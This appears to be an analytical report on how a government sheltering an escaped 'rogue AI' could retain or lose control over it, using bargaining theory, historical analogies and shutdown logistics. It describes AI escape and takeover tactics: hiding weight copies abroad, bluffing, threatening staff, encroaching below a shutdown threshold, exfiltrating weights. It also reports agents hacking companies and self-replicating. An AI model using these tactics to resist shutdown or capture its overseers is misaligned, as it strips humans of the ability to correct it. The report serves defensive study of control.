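# Who Controls Whom When a State Shelters a Rogue AI

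## What sheltering a rogue AI would mean, and what counts as control

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own aims and that no developer or owner can correct or stop. A government shelters such a system, and becomes its host, when it knowingly lets the system run on its territory and protects it from a developer or foreign governments that want it switched off. The host would probably want an advantage over rivals, since a capable system might break into foreign networks or plan military operations better than the host's own staff. Nobody has publicly reported a state doing this. Frederico wrote in *The Fugitive Model*, an essay about AI systems seeking a friendly jurisdiction, that no state had yet moved to give one legal standing.

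The host state would own the buildings and pay for the electricity, while the AI would know things the host did not and do work the host came to need. Which of them had more power over the other would matter to the host's officials and to any foreign government wondering whether threatening the host could still change what the AI did.

This report uses "rogue" more strictly than the headlines do: a sheltered rogue AI would be a system that had fully escaped. In 2026 journalists applied the word to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that overstepped their limits during testing. For example, ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, reported that OpenAI models had hacked another company. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) objected to the label, saying that agents in an Anthropic case had done what human beings told them to do. Sourbut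 (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, sorted the behaviour into types and found that AI systems had already broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments, while full escape remained hypothetical.

An AI can have aims in this sense without having an inner life. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that an AI must be conscious to pose a threat: developers train these systems to pursue complex strategies, whether or not anything in them resembles human planning. The definition does not require catastrophe either. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's early essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* defined a potentially rogue AI by the harm it could do to a large fraction of humanity. But a sheltered AI might do useful work for years and harm nobody in the host country, and the question of control would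 be just as open.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. When it was published in February, the report judged that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed for this, but at levels too low to cause it. Because the definition requires that the AI be outside anyone's control, it is hard to apply to a sheltered AI, which its developer no longer controls but its host state might.

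Most published crisis planning concerns an AI with no fixed location. In an exercise by RAND, the American research organisation, players advising the President learned midway that uncontrolled agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, with no known motive. Vermeer, also writing for RAND, examined three ways to fight a globally distributed rogue AI (a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools) but did not cover more localised cases. A sheltered AI sits in known buildings, so it is easier to find, but it is harder for outsiders to reach because a sovereign state protects the site. The host would be deliberately creating an obstacle similar to one that *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes in war zones, where there may be no outside body with the jurisdiction, physical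 access or security to inspect a dangerous system or shut it down.

### What a large model needs to run

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and whoever copies the file can run the model elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running the model requires loading the weights into the fast memory of specialised chips. If each chip has 140 gigabytes of memory, one running copy needs at least eight chips, roughly a single server, and more if it handles many tasks at once.

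Such a server draws about ten kilowatts, so a single copy is easy to hide, but one copy is of limited use to a state that wants to probe thousands of foreign networks and watch every street camera. Ten thousand such servers would draw about 100 megawatts. Bengio estimated that a cluster of 10,000 chips, of the kind that trained the leading language models at the time, drew about one megawatt. Chips sold since then each draw several times as much.

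Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and without cooling the chips shut down within minutes. The chips also need fast cables between them inside the building, because chips that share one copy of a model exchange intermediate results for every word they produce, so a large model runs badly on machines scattered across the internet. Other links connect the building to whatever the AI works on. People have to replace failed parts, order spares, maintain the substation and guard the gate.

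Neither side could easily find all this elsewhere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the strategic importance of AI chips to that of uranium in the nuclear age, and Just Security describes sweeping American export controls on the most advanced chips. Grid connections are also slow to get. In *The Compute Coalition* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment estimated that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, and concluded that getting power quickly matters more to such projects than energy prices or tax incentives. A government with a data centre already running therefore has something an escaped AI would find hard to get quickly.

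These needs give the host its first hold over the AI. The host can restrict the AI's ability to work at scale, but it can destroy the AI only if no copy of the weights survives elsewhere. The host's hold can also weaken. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect on a rogue AI once it can replicate, manipulate information and secure its own computing or energy.

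### An invented case

Suppose a mid-sized autocracy shelters one AI that escaped from a foreign developer. The AI now runs in two state data centres that together draw about 100 megawatts. The autocracy bought the chips through intermediaries and would struggle to buy more. The ruler first used the AI for cyber operations against foreign networks, liked the results, and over three years added surveillance of the population, dispatch of the power grid (deciding minute by minute which power stations run, and how hard), and military planning.

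The fictional state stands for no real country, but it is a mid-sized autocracy for several reasons. A great power with its own leading AI companies would have less to gain from a fugitive AI. Kempkey and colleagues think fragile states in long conflicts may be especially tempted to replace officials with AI in intelligence, coordination and decision-making, though they describe this only as a plausible pathway that depends on context. An autocracy also concentrates decisions in one person, which is why the historian Yuval Noah Harari considers dictators particularly exposed to manipulation by AI.

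### Four conditions that look alike

Suppose the ruler orders that the AI stop running the grid by midnight and that human dispatchers take over. The outcome depends on which of four conditions the country is in.

If the host commands the AI, the AI gives up the controls when ordered, and the power stays on because the dispatchers still know the job. The host can command a rogue AI, even though nobody can correct it, because the host can take away its machines, which the developer no longer can. The AI complies for as long as refusing would be worse for it. If the host could also retrain the AI to share the ruler's aims, it would have a stolen model rather than a rogue AI.

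If the host and the AI need each other, the host's order starts a negotiation. The host can threaten to switch off servers, the AI can threaten to stop running the cyber operations, and both lose if either threat is carried out. The AI might agree to leave the grid in exchange for more computing power. Just Security writes of countries that rely on foreign AI that "the mere fact of dependence creates leverage," and here both sides have that leverage. A ruler can easily mistake this arrangement for command, because a partner with something to lose will carry out most ordinary requests.

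If the host depends on the AI but can still overrule it, the order to take it off the grid works but harms the country. Because the experienced dispatchers have retired, parts of the country lose power for days and factories stand idle, but the AI no longer runs the grid. The AI may lose very little, for instance if copies of it run abroad, so the host's position depends on having a working switch and a ruler willing to accept the damage from using it.

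If the AI has captured the host, the order fails or is never given. Capture means, roughly, that the host can no longer stop or overrule the AI on matters the host cares about, and cannot restore that ability without relying on something the AI can alter. The dispatchers' consoles might stop responding, or the ruler might never give the order because every adviser has seen figures from the AI showing that it would be madness.

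That last possibility makes capture hard to tell from command. In both, the AI carries out the orders that the ruler actually gives, so years of obedience are weak evidence for either. The difference appears only when the ruler wants something that conflicts with the AI's aims. Dependence and capture also resemble each other, since in both the host would dread switching the AI off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification of incidents on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", and the same difference separates a dependent host, which can still overrule the AI, from a captured one, which cannot.

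One sound objection to the four categories is that control comes in degrees, so four are too few. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that loss of control varies in severity and over time, and that it can build up through drift and dependency without any single identifiable event. The autocracy might command the AI in surveillance, where the old security service still keeps its own files, but depend on it heavily in grid dispatch. It is therefore safer to judge control separately for each function than for the whole state, provided that somebody also checks whether the AI can use its position in one function to protect its position in another.

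A host can slide from command towards capture without any hostile move. Hendrycks and colleagues describe authority passing to AI through a series of small decisions, each of which saves time or money, until people have lost the skills to take over again and can no longer accept the consequences of switching the AI off. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes this passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions under competitive pressure or out of trust, from active loss of control, in which the AI circumvents or opposes oversight. A rogue AI serving a host could benefit from the passive kind for years before it needed the active kind. Keeping officials who can intervene may slow the process. According to Kempkey and colleagues, the danger is much smaller where AI assists such officials than where it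 replaces them.

There may also be nobody in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without the AI gaining it. If a botched handover brought down the grid and the data centres with it, the ruler would lose control of the electricity supply and the AI would gain nothing.

### Why owning the machines settles nothing

The autocracy holds legal title to both data centres and every chip in them, and it could declare the AI state property by decree, but the decree would change nothing inside the buildings. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that a government gains no advantage from a claim of ownership alone, because it can't control the AI until somebody has secured it. The paper also notes that a server's owner can power it off or remove its drives even if the AI on it is encrypted. That is real control, but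 it comes from physical access to the machine, not from legal title.

A state can also have physical reach over hardware it does not own, as when an American company owns a computing cluster on that state's territory. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, from Brookings, treats ownership as one source of risk alongside location, workloads and the host-country environment. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), offers a more useful measure than ownership. It describes AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to act deliberately and make independent decisions about AI, along a spectrum of interdependent arrangements. The autocracy could own everything and still have little of that capacity.

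### The tests, and what history can add

To place the autocracy among the four conditions, analysts start with what the host and the AI could each withhold from the other, which shows where the bargaining strength lies. They check whether anyone could really cut the electricity at both sites, and whether that would stop the AI or only the copies running there. They trace the AI's network access to find which ministries and control rooms it could tamper with. For each job the AI does, they estimate the damage from losing it by comparing how long the host would need to restore the service without the AI with how long the country could go without the service. They also check the AI's reports against sources it cannot alter. If the ruler relies on the AI to prevent coups, they assess whether it has become strong enough to overthrow the ruler. They can compare the whole pattern with past security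 chiefs who gained power over their rulers. This evidence informs a judgment on whether the AI has captured the host, and then a decision on when and how to act.

There is no sheltered AI to study, so several of these tests rely on human history, which is useful for showing how leverage shifts. A ruler who lets one servant hold the only list of informants has fewer options afterward, and the same would be true if the servant were a machine. Past cases also show which concessions came early, which warnings rulers ignored, and what rulers could still do at a late stage.

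History gives no basis for estimating how likely the AI case is, because there are no known instances. Even the human record is skewed, since chroniclers wrote more about guards who killed an emperor than about guards who served quietly. Kempkey and colleagues had the same problem when they studied how smaller wars might affect loss of control over AI. They found little direct historical or empirical evidence and declined to put numbers on the risk because the numbers would be falsely precise.

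A rogue AI also differs from a human security chief, in some ways that favour the AI and others that favour the state. Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence would work on a powerful rogue AI, which might not respond to punishment as a human adversary does. A security chief has a family, a bank account and a fear of prison. An AI with a second copy can also be in two cities at once. But the AI needs a continuous 100 megawatts of electricity, and the state could copy it and question the copy a thousand times in a sealed room.

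## Listing what the host and the AI each hold over the other

The host's 100-megawatt power supply and the AI's hidden second copy are both leverage, since each lets one side threaten the other with a loss. Most of the host's leverage is visible from outside the data centre, but much of the AI's is not, so an analyst who counts only buildings and guards will overrate the host. A written list of everything either side could withhold corrects for this, provided there is some way to weigh the entries.

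### Power as the other side's dependence

*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962), a sociology paper, offers a simple way to weigh what the host and the AI hold over each other. Emerson objected to calling anyone powerful without naming whom they have power over, because the same person may dominate one acquaintance and obey another. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance in B that A could overcome, and proposed that it equals B's dependence on A. That dependence grows the more B wants what A controls, and shrinks if B could get the same thing elsewhere without giving up too much.

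Each side's power over the other therefore equals the other's dependence on it. The AI depends on the host for chips, electricity and protection, and the host depends on the AI for its work. In the invented autocracy, the ruler may value the cyber operations most but depend on the AI more for grid dispatch, because hackers are available for hire and the experienced dispatchers have retired.

Subtracting one side's power from the other's shows who has the advantage, but the amount of power each side holds also matters. When two parties depend heavily and equally on each other, neither has the advantage, yet each can push the other into things it would otherwise refuse.

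Emerson drew mainly on research into small groups, though he meant the theory to cover nations as well. He claimed to know only the direction of each factor's effect, not its size.

### A bargain in numbers

Bargaining theory puts sizes on these dependencies. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked how two rational parties would divide the gains from cooperation if either could refuse a deal. He set a few conditions, among them that the parties waste nothing and that parties in identical positions get identical shares. Only one division meets them all: the one that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. A side's gain is its share minus its outside option, which is what it would have if the relationship ended today. When value can pass freely between the parties, the solution is short:

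share = own outside option + half of (total value − both outside options)

Suppose cooperation is worth 100 in total, and without it the host would get 40 and the AI 10. Cooperation then adds 50, and each side takes 25 of that, so the host gets 65 and the AI 35. The product of their gains is 25 × 25, or 625, whereas a split of 70 to 30 would yield 30 × 20, or 600. The host's share stands for work done on the host's terms, and the AI's for computing power and freedom to pursue its own aims.

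If the host dismisses its own experts, its outside option falls to 10. Cooperation then adds 80 instead of 50, and the two sides split the total evenly. Officials could truthfully report that the partnership had never been more valuable, but only because the host has less to fall back on. If the AI then finds somewhere else to run, its outside option rises to 40. The host now gets 35 and the AI 65, the reverse of their original shares, even though the host still owns every machine.

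The host may not know the AI's outside option, which gives the AI a reason to bluff. In the starting position, the host's option is worth 40 and the AI's is worth 10. If the AI convinces the host that a copy is already running abroad, so that its own option also appears to be worth 40, its share rises from 35 to 50. The host can also underestimate the AI's option. If it wrongly thinks the AI has nowhere else to go, it will offer 35 to a system that could get 40 by leaving, and the arrangement will collapse even though a fairer split would have left both better off.

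Nobody could measure the 40 or the 10 in a real case, so the arithmetic can show which side a change would favor but can't forecast the actual split. It also assumes that the two sides bargain equally well. If the AI argued better than the ministers and took 70 per cent of what cooperation adds, it would start with 45 instead of 35. No court would enforce the deal, so either side could reopen it as soon as its outside option improved.

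### The inventory

The list below shows what the autocracy, in its third year, and the AI might hold over each other. The entries are inferences from what large models need and how governments behave.

| Asset | Who holds it | What would destroy its value | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and chips | Host | The AI obtains enough chips elsewhere | Shrinks as chips fail and export controls block replacements |
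| Electricity and cooling | Host | Nobody can, or dares to, cut them off | Shrinks as more services rely on the AI |
| Protection from foreign states | Host | Another state offers it, or the pursuers give up | Grows if the hunt intensifies |
| Power to hand the AI over | Host | Copies survive elsewhere, or no state wants the AI | Shrinks if the AI spreads |
| Staff who can work without the AI | Host | Dismissal, retirement, lack of practice | Shrinks unless the host keeps training them |
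| Substitute AI models | Host | A foreign supplier withdraws access | Grows as published models improve |
| Skill in cyber operations and planning | AI | The host obtains a comparable model | Shrinks as other models catch up |
| Daily running of the grid and surveillance | AI | Trained people take the work back | Grows as staff leave |
| Knowledge of state secrets | AI | Publication, or a change of ruler | Grows |
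| Copies of the weights abroad | AI | Foreign police find them, or nobody supplies chips | Hard to observe, may grow |
| Offers from rival hosts | AI | States agree not to shelter it | Grows as its abilities become known |
| Officials who want to keep the AI | AI | A purge, or an obvious betrayal by the AI | Grows with the number of offices it serves |

Some entries describe the same dependence twice. For example, the AI's hold over the grid is strong because the host has lost its dispatchers, so counting the two separately would exaggerate the AI's position. The electricity entry matters only if the threat to cut the supply is credible, which needs a separate test. Most of the host's holds over the AI weaken with time, which is one reason for a host to act early.

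Substitute models have changed more in recent years than any other entry in this list. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how an American export directive in June 2026 led one developer to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, cutting off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning. A host that replaced its fugitive AI with a rented foreign model would still depend on an outside party. Open-weight models are safer in this respect because anyone can download the weights. The paper also reports a British and American assessment from July 2026 in which one such model, Kimi K3, attacked a simulated company network. Breaking through took 32 steps, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The host could run a model like that on chips it already owns. It would therefore have substantial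 cyber capability without the fugitive AI, and that capability will grow with each better release.

A rival host would shift power from the autocracy to the AI. Emerson illustrated the effect with two children who have only each other to play with and take turns choosing the game. When a third child moves in and befriends one of them, the child who now has two playmates slowly comes to dominate the old one, even if none of the three understands why. Similarly, if a neighbouring state told the AI it had a spare data centre, the autocracy would lose some of its power over the AI even if the AI never moved. The AI would need only one rival host, though hosts with enough capacity may be scarce, since Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of frontier computing power.

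Part of the host's leverage over the AI comes from a threat that the host's enemies create. As long as foreign governments would seize or destroy the AI, the host's border guards and air defences are useful to it. If those governments lost interest or offered the AI terms, the host would lose that part of its leverage. If they agreed never to shelter the AI, they would strengthen the host's position against it, whether or not they meant to. Such an agreement would deny the AI alternatives to the host, which is one of four ways Emerson listed for an unequal relationship to move back towards balance. The weaker party can also want less of what the stronger one supplies, find other sources, or give the stronger one more to lose. The host could try all four, for example by retraining dispatchers or by giving the AI computing power that it could not get anywhere else.

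Splits within the government may matter more than anything in the surrounding region. The air force depends on the AI for planning, the interior ministry for surveillance and the energy ministry for the grid, so the host may not act as one. Emerson compared a position like the AI's to that of a lender whose borrowers are connected only through the lender. Each ministry might accept worse terms than the government as a whole would, and the air force chief might resist a shutdown that the energy minister wanted. An analyst should therefore ask which offices would lose most if the AI left, and whether their heads could block or delay an order from the ruler.

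A host can also adapt without regaining any power. Emerson used the term "cost reduction" for cases where the weaker party changes its values until the stronger party's demands no longer hurt. A ruler who once insisted on choosing military targets might come to see the choice as a tedious technical matter. Relations with the AI would then look excellent, but the host would be just as exposed to the next demand.

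### Al-Qaeda and the Taliban

Afghanistan between 1996 and 2001 is a test case for the method because it sheltered a dangerous and wanted guest. The Taliban, an Islamist movement, controlled most of the country. Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, arrived in May 1996 from Sudan, his previous host. *The Foundation of the New Terrorism*, a chapter of the report by the 9/11 Commission (the official American inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001), describes him as weaker then than at any time since his early days in the war against the Soviet Union. Sudan's government, which held what he needed and did not need him much, had pushed him out and had apparently seized his businesses and bank accounts.

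The Taliban gave al-Qaeda territory for training camps and let its members enter and leave without visas, import weapons, drive with defence ministry licence plates and send cash on the state airline. American intelligence estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 fighters passed through camps that bin Laden supported, although *The Foundation of the New Terrorism* puts the number who joined al-Qaeda itself at no more than a few hundred.

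In return the Taliban got money and military help. The 9/11 Commission's *Al Qaeda's Means and Methods to Raise, Move, and Use Money* gives a CIA estimate that al-Qaeda's activities cost about $30 million a year, almost all of it from donations, and lists the Taliban among the recipients of its spending. Long War Journal (2008) quoted the terrorism scholar Rohan Gunaratna as saying that al-Qaeda had spent $100 million buying loyalty in various Islamist groups, including the Taliban. That total covers several groups and an unstated number of years, so it is little help in estimating what the Taliban alone received.

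The military help was harder to replace. By 2001 the Taliban hoped to defeat the Northern Alliance, their last serious opponent in the civil war. According to the 9/11 Commission, their leader, Mullah Omar, depended on al-Qaeda for vital support in the fighting and for the assassination of the Alliance's commander, Ahmad Shah Massoud. Meanwhile, bin Laden's alternatives to Taliban shelter had improved. He had rebuilt his network of donors, and in 1999 Iraqi officials reportedly offered him refuge, which he declined because Afghanistan still suited him better.

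Bin Laden's conduct fits this shift only in part, because he was disobedient from the start. In March 1997, while he was still fairly weak, he broke a promise to the Taliban to be discreet by giving an inflammatory interview to CNN. Omar then "invited" him to move to Kandahar, probably to keep a closer eye on him, and he went. The stakes were far higher in 2001, when Omar reportedly opposed a major attack on the United States. When members of al-Qaeda's council objected to the plan that August, bin Laden replied that Omar had no authority to stop jihad outside Afghanistan, and he went ahead although most of the council reportedly disagreed. Al-Qaeda's men killed Massoud on 9 September, two days before the attacks. The 9/11 Commission reports that bin Laden's military chief had hoped this death would appease the Taliban.

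Much of this account comes from interrogations of captured al-Qaeda members, and the 9/11 Commission thought it was probably incomplete. Other evidence suggests that Omar had forbidden less than the account implies. The commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* (2004) mentions an intelligence report in which bin Laden said Omar had given him a free hand in any country, asking only that he not claim responsibility for attacks in Pakistan or Saudi Arabia.

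Dependence may not explain why Omar kept bin Laden, either; he may simply have agreed with him. In 1998 Omar promised the Saudi intelligence chief that he would expel bin Laden, then refused that September in a meeting that ended in shouting. Saudi Arabia, one of only three states that recognised the Taliban government, suspended relations. United Nations sanctions on trade and travel followed in 1999, and an arms embargo in December 2000, without visible effect on Omar. The Taliban could have got at least part of what al-Qaeda provided from Pakistan's military intelligence service, which was their main patron and kept supplying them. Omar had at least one subordinate executed for opposing his policy on bin Laden. Long War Journal (2009) described declassified documents in which American officials, as early as 1998, saw Omar moving towards bin Laden's pan-Islamic views.

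A list drawn up in early 2001 would have shown that Omar had a weak hold over bin Laden, but not whether he wanted a stronger one. Foreign governments would face the same difficulty with a ruler who had come to share the AI's view of the world. Offering the Taliban money for bin Laden might have been one way to find out what Omar wanted. Two American officials suggested asking the Saudis to offer $250 million, about eight times al-Qaeda's yearly spending, but nothing came of the idea.

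The inventory would also have missed the largest item, the retaliation that the guest could bring on the host by attacking someone else. An American-led campaign drove the Taliban from Kabul in November 2001 and from Kandahar in December, and they did not return to power until 2021. Bin Laden escaped and lived for almost ten more years. For the autocracy, the equivalent risk would be that the AI, for its own reasons, launches a cyberattack on a great power from the host's territory. An AI with copies abroad might lose little in the retaliation.

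### Cortés and his allies

Al-Qaeda never tried to rule Afghanistan, but *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a post by James Miller on the forum LessWrong, describes a newcomer who did take power. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Steel, gunpowder and horses gave him an edge over the Aztecs, but not an overwhelming one, and he stood a chance only because local peoples who opposed the Aztecs joined him. Miller infers that the first AIs to seek power might also need human collaborators, and might act before they were sure of winning, for fear that rival AIs would take power first. Because the Spanish brought their allies lasting benefits, Miller concludes that an AI might keep its promises if it valued a reputation for doing so.

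A host government would be in the position of Tlaxcala, the state that became Cortés's most important ally. Cortés could not do without Tlaxcala while the Aztec empire stood. After the empire fell and more Spaniards arrived, he and his successors needed Tlaxcala much less. The Tlaxcalans kept valuable privileges, but as subjects of the Spanish crown. As in the bargaining example, the Spaniards' outside option had improved without any matching improvement in the Tlaxcalans' own.

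Miller acknowledges that the comparison assumes several competing AIs and no sudden leap in ability by any of them. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, had earlier used the same conquest to suggest how a small force might take over, but he warned that he was not a historian and that such cases prove nothing about AI. The Spanish also had an advantage unrelated to their cunning, because smallpox killed a great many of the Aztecs during the war.

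The more serious difficulty for a sheltered AI is that it may not be able to recover from a defeat, as Cortés did. He had disabled his own ships so that his men could not sail home, but when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520, he retreated to Tlaxcala, and ships from the Caribbean brought him more men and horses. He took the city the following year. An AI with a single host may have no second base and nobody to send it chips. That gives it a strong reason to avoid an open break, and gives the host a hold that Tlaxcala never had over Cortés. The host would lose that hold if even one copy of the weights survived in another country with the chips and the will to run it, because the AI could then retreat there.

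## Testing whether the host could still cut the power

In its third year the autocracy could still switch off both data centres, which its officials might call their strongest source of leverage. The switch gives the host leverage only if the threat is credible, meaning the AI expects the host to carry it out because it can and would consider the consequences worth accepting. An analyst has to find out whether the host can cut the power, whether it would accept the consequences, and whether the AI believes that it would. The answers may differ, because a ruler with a working switch may be too afraid to use it, while the AI may still fear a switch that nobody has maintained for years.

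In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), the economist Thomas Schelling reserves the word "threat" for a declaration that you will do something you would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is only a warning, because you would want to call them anyway, but telling him that you will shoot is a threat. A listener only has to understand a warning, but he will ignore a threat unless the speaker seems to have left himself little choice about carrying it out. Over three years, the autocracy goes from warning the AI to threatening it, though the wording stays the same.

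### Switching off two buildings

Engineers design data centres to survive a power failure. When the grid fails, batteries power the servers for some minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators can often run for a day or more on fuel stored at the site. Opening the breakers at the substation would achieve little unless staff also disabled the generators. They would have to do both at the same time, since cutting one source first would warn the AI that they might cut the other.

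Staff should cut the data cables before the power lines, because an AI running on batteries might have time to send its weights abroad. A 1,000-gigabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and under two minutes over one ten times as fast. The order also has to reach staff by a route on which the AI cannot block or forge it, so the choice of route depends on which networks the AI can access.

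Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from September 2026, points out that a strong AI system runs across many computers and has no single plug to pull. The autocracy has an easier task, because it only has to shut off two substations, perhaps a few dozen generators and a handful of cables, all inside its own fences.

The people who would have to cut the power may be less reliable than the equipment. The order would pass from the ruler to a minister, then to a site director and a shift engineer, and any of them might hesitate. The engineer would know that hospitals could lose power and that, if the cut failed, the AI would still have the surveillance files on her family.

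Schelling described a robber with six bullets holding up twenty men. They can overpower him if they accept losing six men, but he wins if nobody will go first, and he can make that more likely by announcing that he will shoot whoever moves first. An AI that watched the engineers could do much the same by privately threatening each of them with what it would publish about the first one to touch a breaker. Nobody has seen an AI do this to protect itself in a host state, so the case is conjecture. The host can still prepare for it with little effort by naming in advance the people who will cut the power at each site, along with deputies, and having them act together on one signal. It should choose people whose careers do not depend on the AI.

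Making a pause the default response to an alarm can also help. OpenAI adopted this rule after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. According to Axios, when a monitor raises an alarm, responders must now pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. An autocracy would find this hard to copy because its officials have good reason to wait for the ruler's orders.

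### When the cut costs more than it saves

Suppose the host can cut the power. Whether it would do so depends on three quantities. The first, q, is the chance that the cut ends the AI. The second, L, is what the host loses by leaving the AI running after it has defied an order. The third, C, is what the host loses by going without the AI's services, and it depends largely on how long the host would need to replace them.

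If the host does nothing, it loses L. If it cuts the power, it pays C for certain and still loses L with a probability of 1 − q, because the AI may survive. Cutting is the smaller loss when C + (1 − q) × L is less than L, which simplifies to

q × L > C

A rational host cuts the power only when this condition holds. L is what the host loses after an act of defiance. While the AI behaves, L is small and the host has no reason to cut the power, so it can hold a credible threat for years without carrying it out.

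The figures below are invented and set L at 100 throughout. The last two rows show what would have happened if only one thing had changed since year one.

| Situation | q | C | q × L | Would the host cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 0.95 | 30 | 95 | Yes |
| Year three | 0.4 | 70 | 40 | No |
| Year three, if the AI had made no more copies | 0.95 | 70 | 95 | Yes |
| Year three, if the host had kept its own experts | 0.4 | 30 | 40 | Yes |

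By year three, the host's threat to cut the power is empty, even though the switch still works. Copies of the AI have spread and the host has lost experts, and neither change alone would have made the threat empty. The decline is easy to miss because the energy ministry knows about the retired dispatchers, the security service worries about copies abroad, and perhaps nobody considers the two together.

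The AI can also choose how far to provoke the host. In year one, the host would cut the power over any defiance that harmed it by more than about 32 (30 divided by 0.95). By year three, the threshold has risen to 175. An AI that understood this could keep the harm from each encroachment below 175, and the host would complain but tolerate it. An attempt to take command of the army might still exceed the threshold.

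To make the threat credible again at L = 100, the host would have to raise q above 0.7 by finding copies or bring C below 40 by training people. Training is more reliable because it happens inside the country, where the ruler can check its progress, while finding copies depends on foreign police and luck.

The rule is too harsh in treating a cut as worthless if it fails to end the AI. An AI that lost 100 megawatts and fell back on one hidden server could do much less than before. With the year-three figures, the cut would be worthwhile if surviving copies could do less than half the harm the AI could have done at full strength. But a surviving copy might retaliate, for instance by publishing state secrets, and the host would have to add the expected damage to C. An analyst should estimate both effects before calling a threat empty.

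### Why copies weaken the threat

Suppose the AI has hidden four copies abroad, where the host cannot cut their power, and the host and its allies have an 80 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the searches succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting all four is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Even searches this effective would therefore leave q close to its year-three value. The odds improve if the copies share a landlord or a human helper, since finding one might then lead to the rest. A copy could also be stored on a drive without running, as long as somebody is willing to load it later.

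An AI with good machines elsewhere would also have less to lose, so it might believe every word of the threat and not care.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether an AI could make such copies by breaking into other computers. Researchers at Palisade Research, a laboratory that studies AI risk, told AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered queries. Open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's.

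Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, or 6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, succeeded in 29 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse the task, or 81 per cent. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero to 33 per cent between August 2025 and March 2026. Opus 4 took full control of the target machine in every run but usually failed to transfer the weights or get the copy running, so the improvement came in those later steps.

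Air and colleagues also let copies make further copies. In one trial, a fairly small Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports the team's view that shutting down such a chain would be a jurisdictional nightmare. The autocracy would find it especially hard, since few foreign police forces would want to help a state that had sheltered the AI.

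Critics thought the results sounded more alarming than they were. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* noted that the researchers had told the models to replicate, given them tools and pointed them at vulnerable machines. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told the site that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to feasibly copy itself. Moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would also attract attention. Air and colleagues concede much of this. Their targets had none of the defences of a real company, and few machines on the internet have suitable chips, so finding them would probably be the main obstacle. They also built a simulator in which Opus made 13,000 copies in twelve hours, but The Decoder reports that they call this an upper limit because it assumes unlimited targets.

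The objection about soft targets is somewhat weaker now that OpenAI's agents have got into Hugging Face, a real company. The objection about size is stronger, but it mainly concerns how much work the copies could do. An AI trying only to outlast a shutdown needs just one server. The experiment also doesn't show whether an AI would try to copy itself on its own initiative. Air and colleagues cite Britain's AI Security Institute, which had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. That finding would not apply to a rogue AI that had already fled its developer.

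The Institute (AISI) divides replication in the wild into separate abilities, including obtaining the weights, installing them on new machines and acquiring money or computing power. The autocracy's AI got its weights out when it escaped. The host may be supplying the rest by using the AI to break into foreign networks, which is the work the ruler values most. Every successful operation gives the AI access to machines the host does not control and a good excuse for sending data to them. If the AI is gaining the remaining abilities this way, these operations are also lowering q.

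### An AI with no address

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) is the fullest treatment of what a government faces once copies are everywhere. It assumes a catastrophic threat that has spread around the world or soon will, and evaluates what the United States could do alone and at short notice. None of the three options it covers is dependable.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations. Even then the machines might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and data centres tend to be solid buildings. Other nuclear powers could mistake the attack for a first strike. The pulse would also wreck the power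 grids that people would need to fight back.

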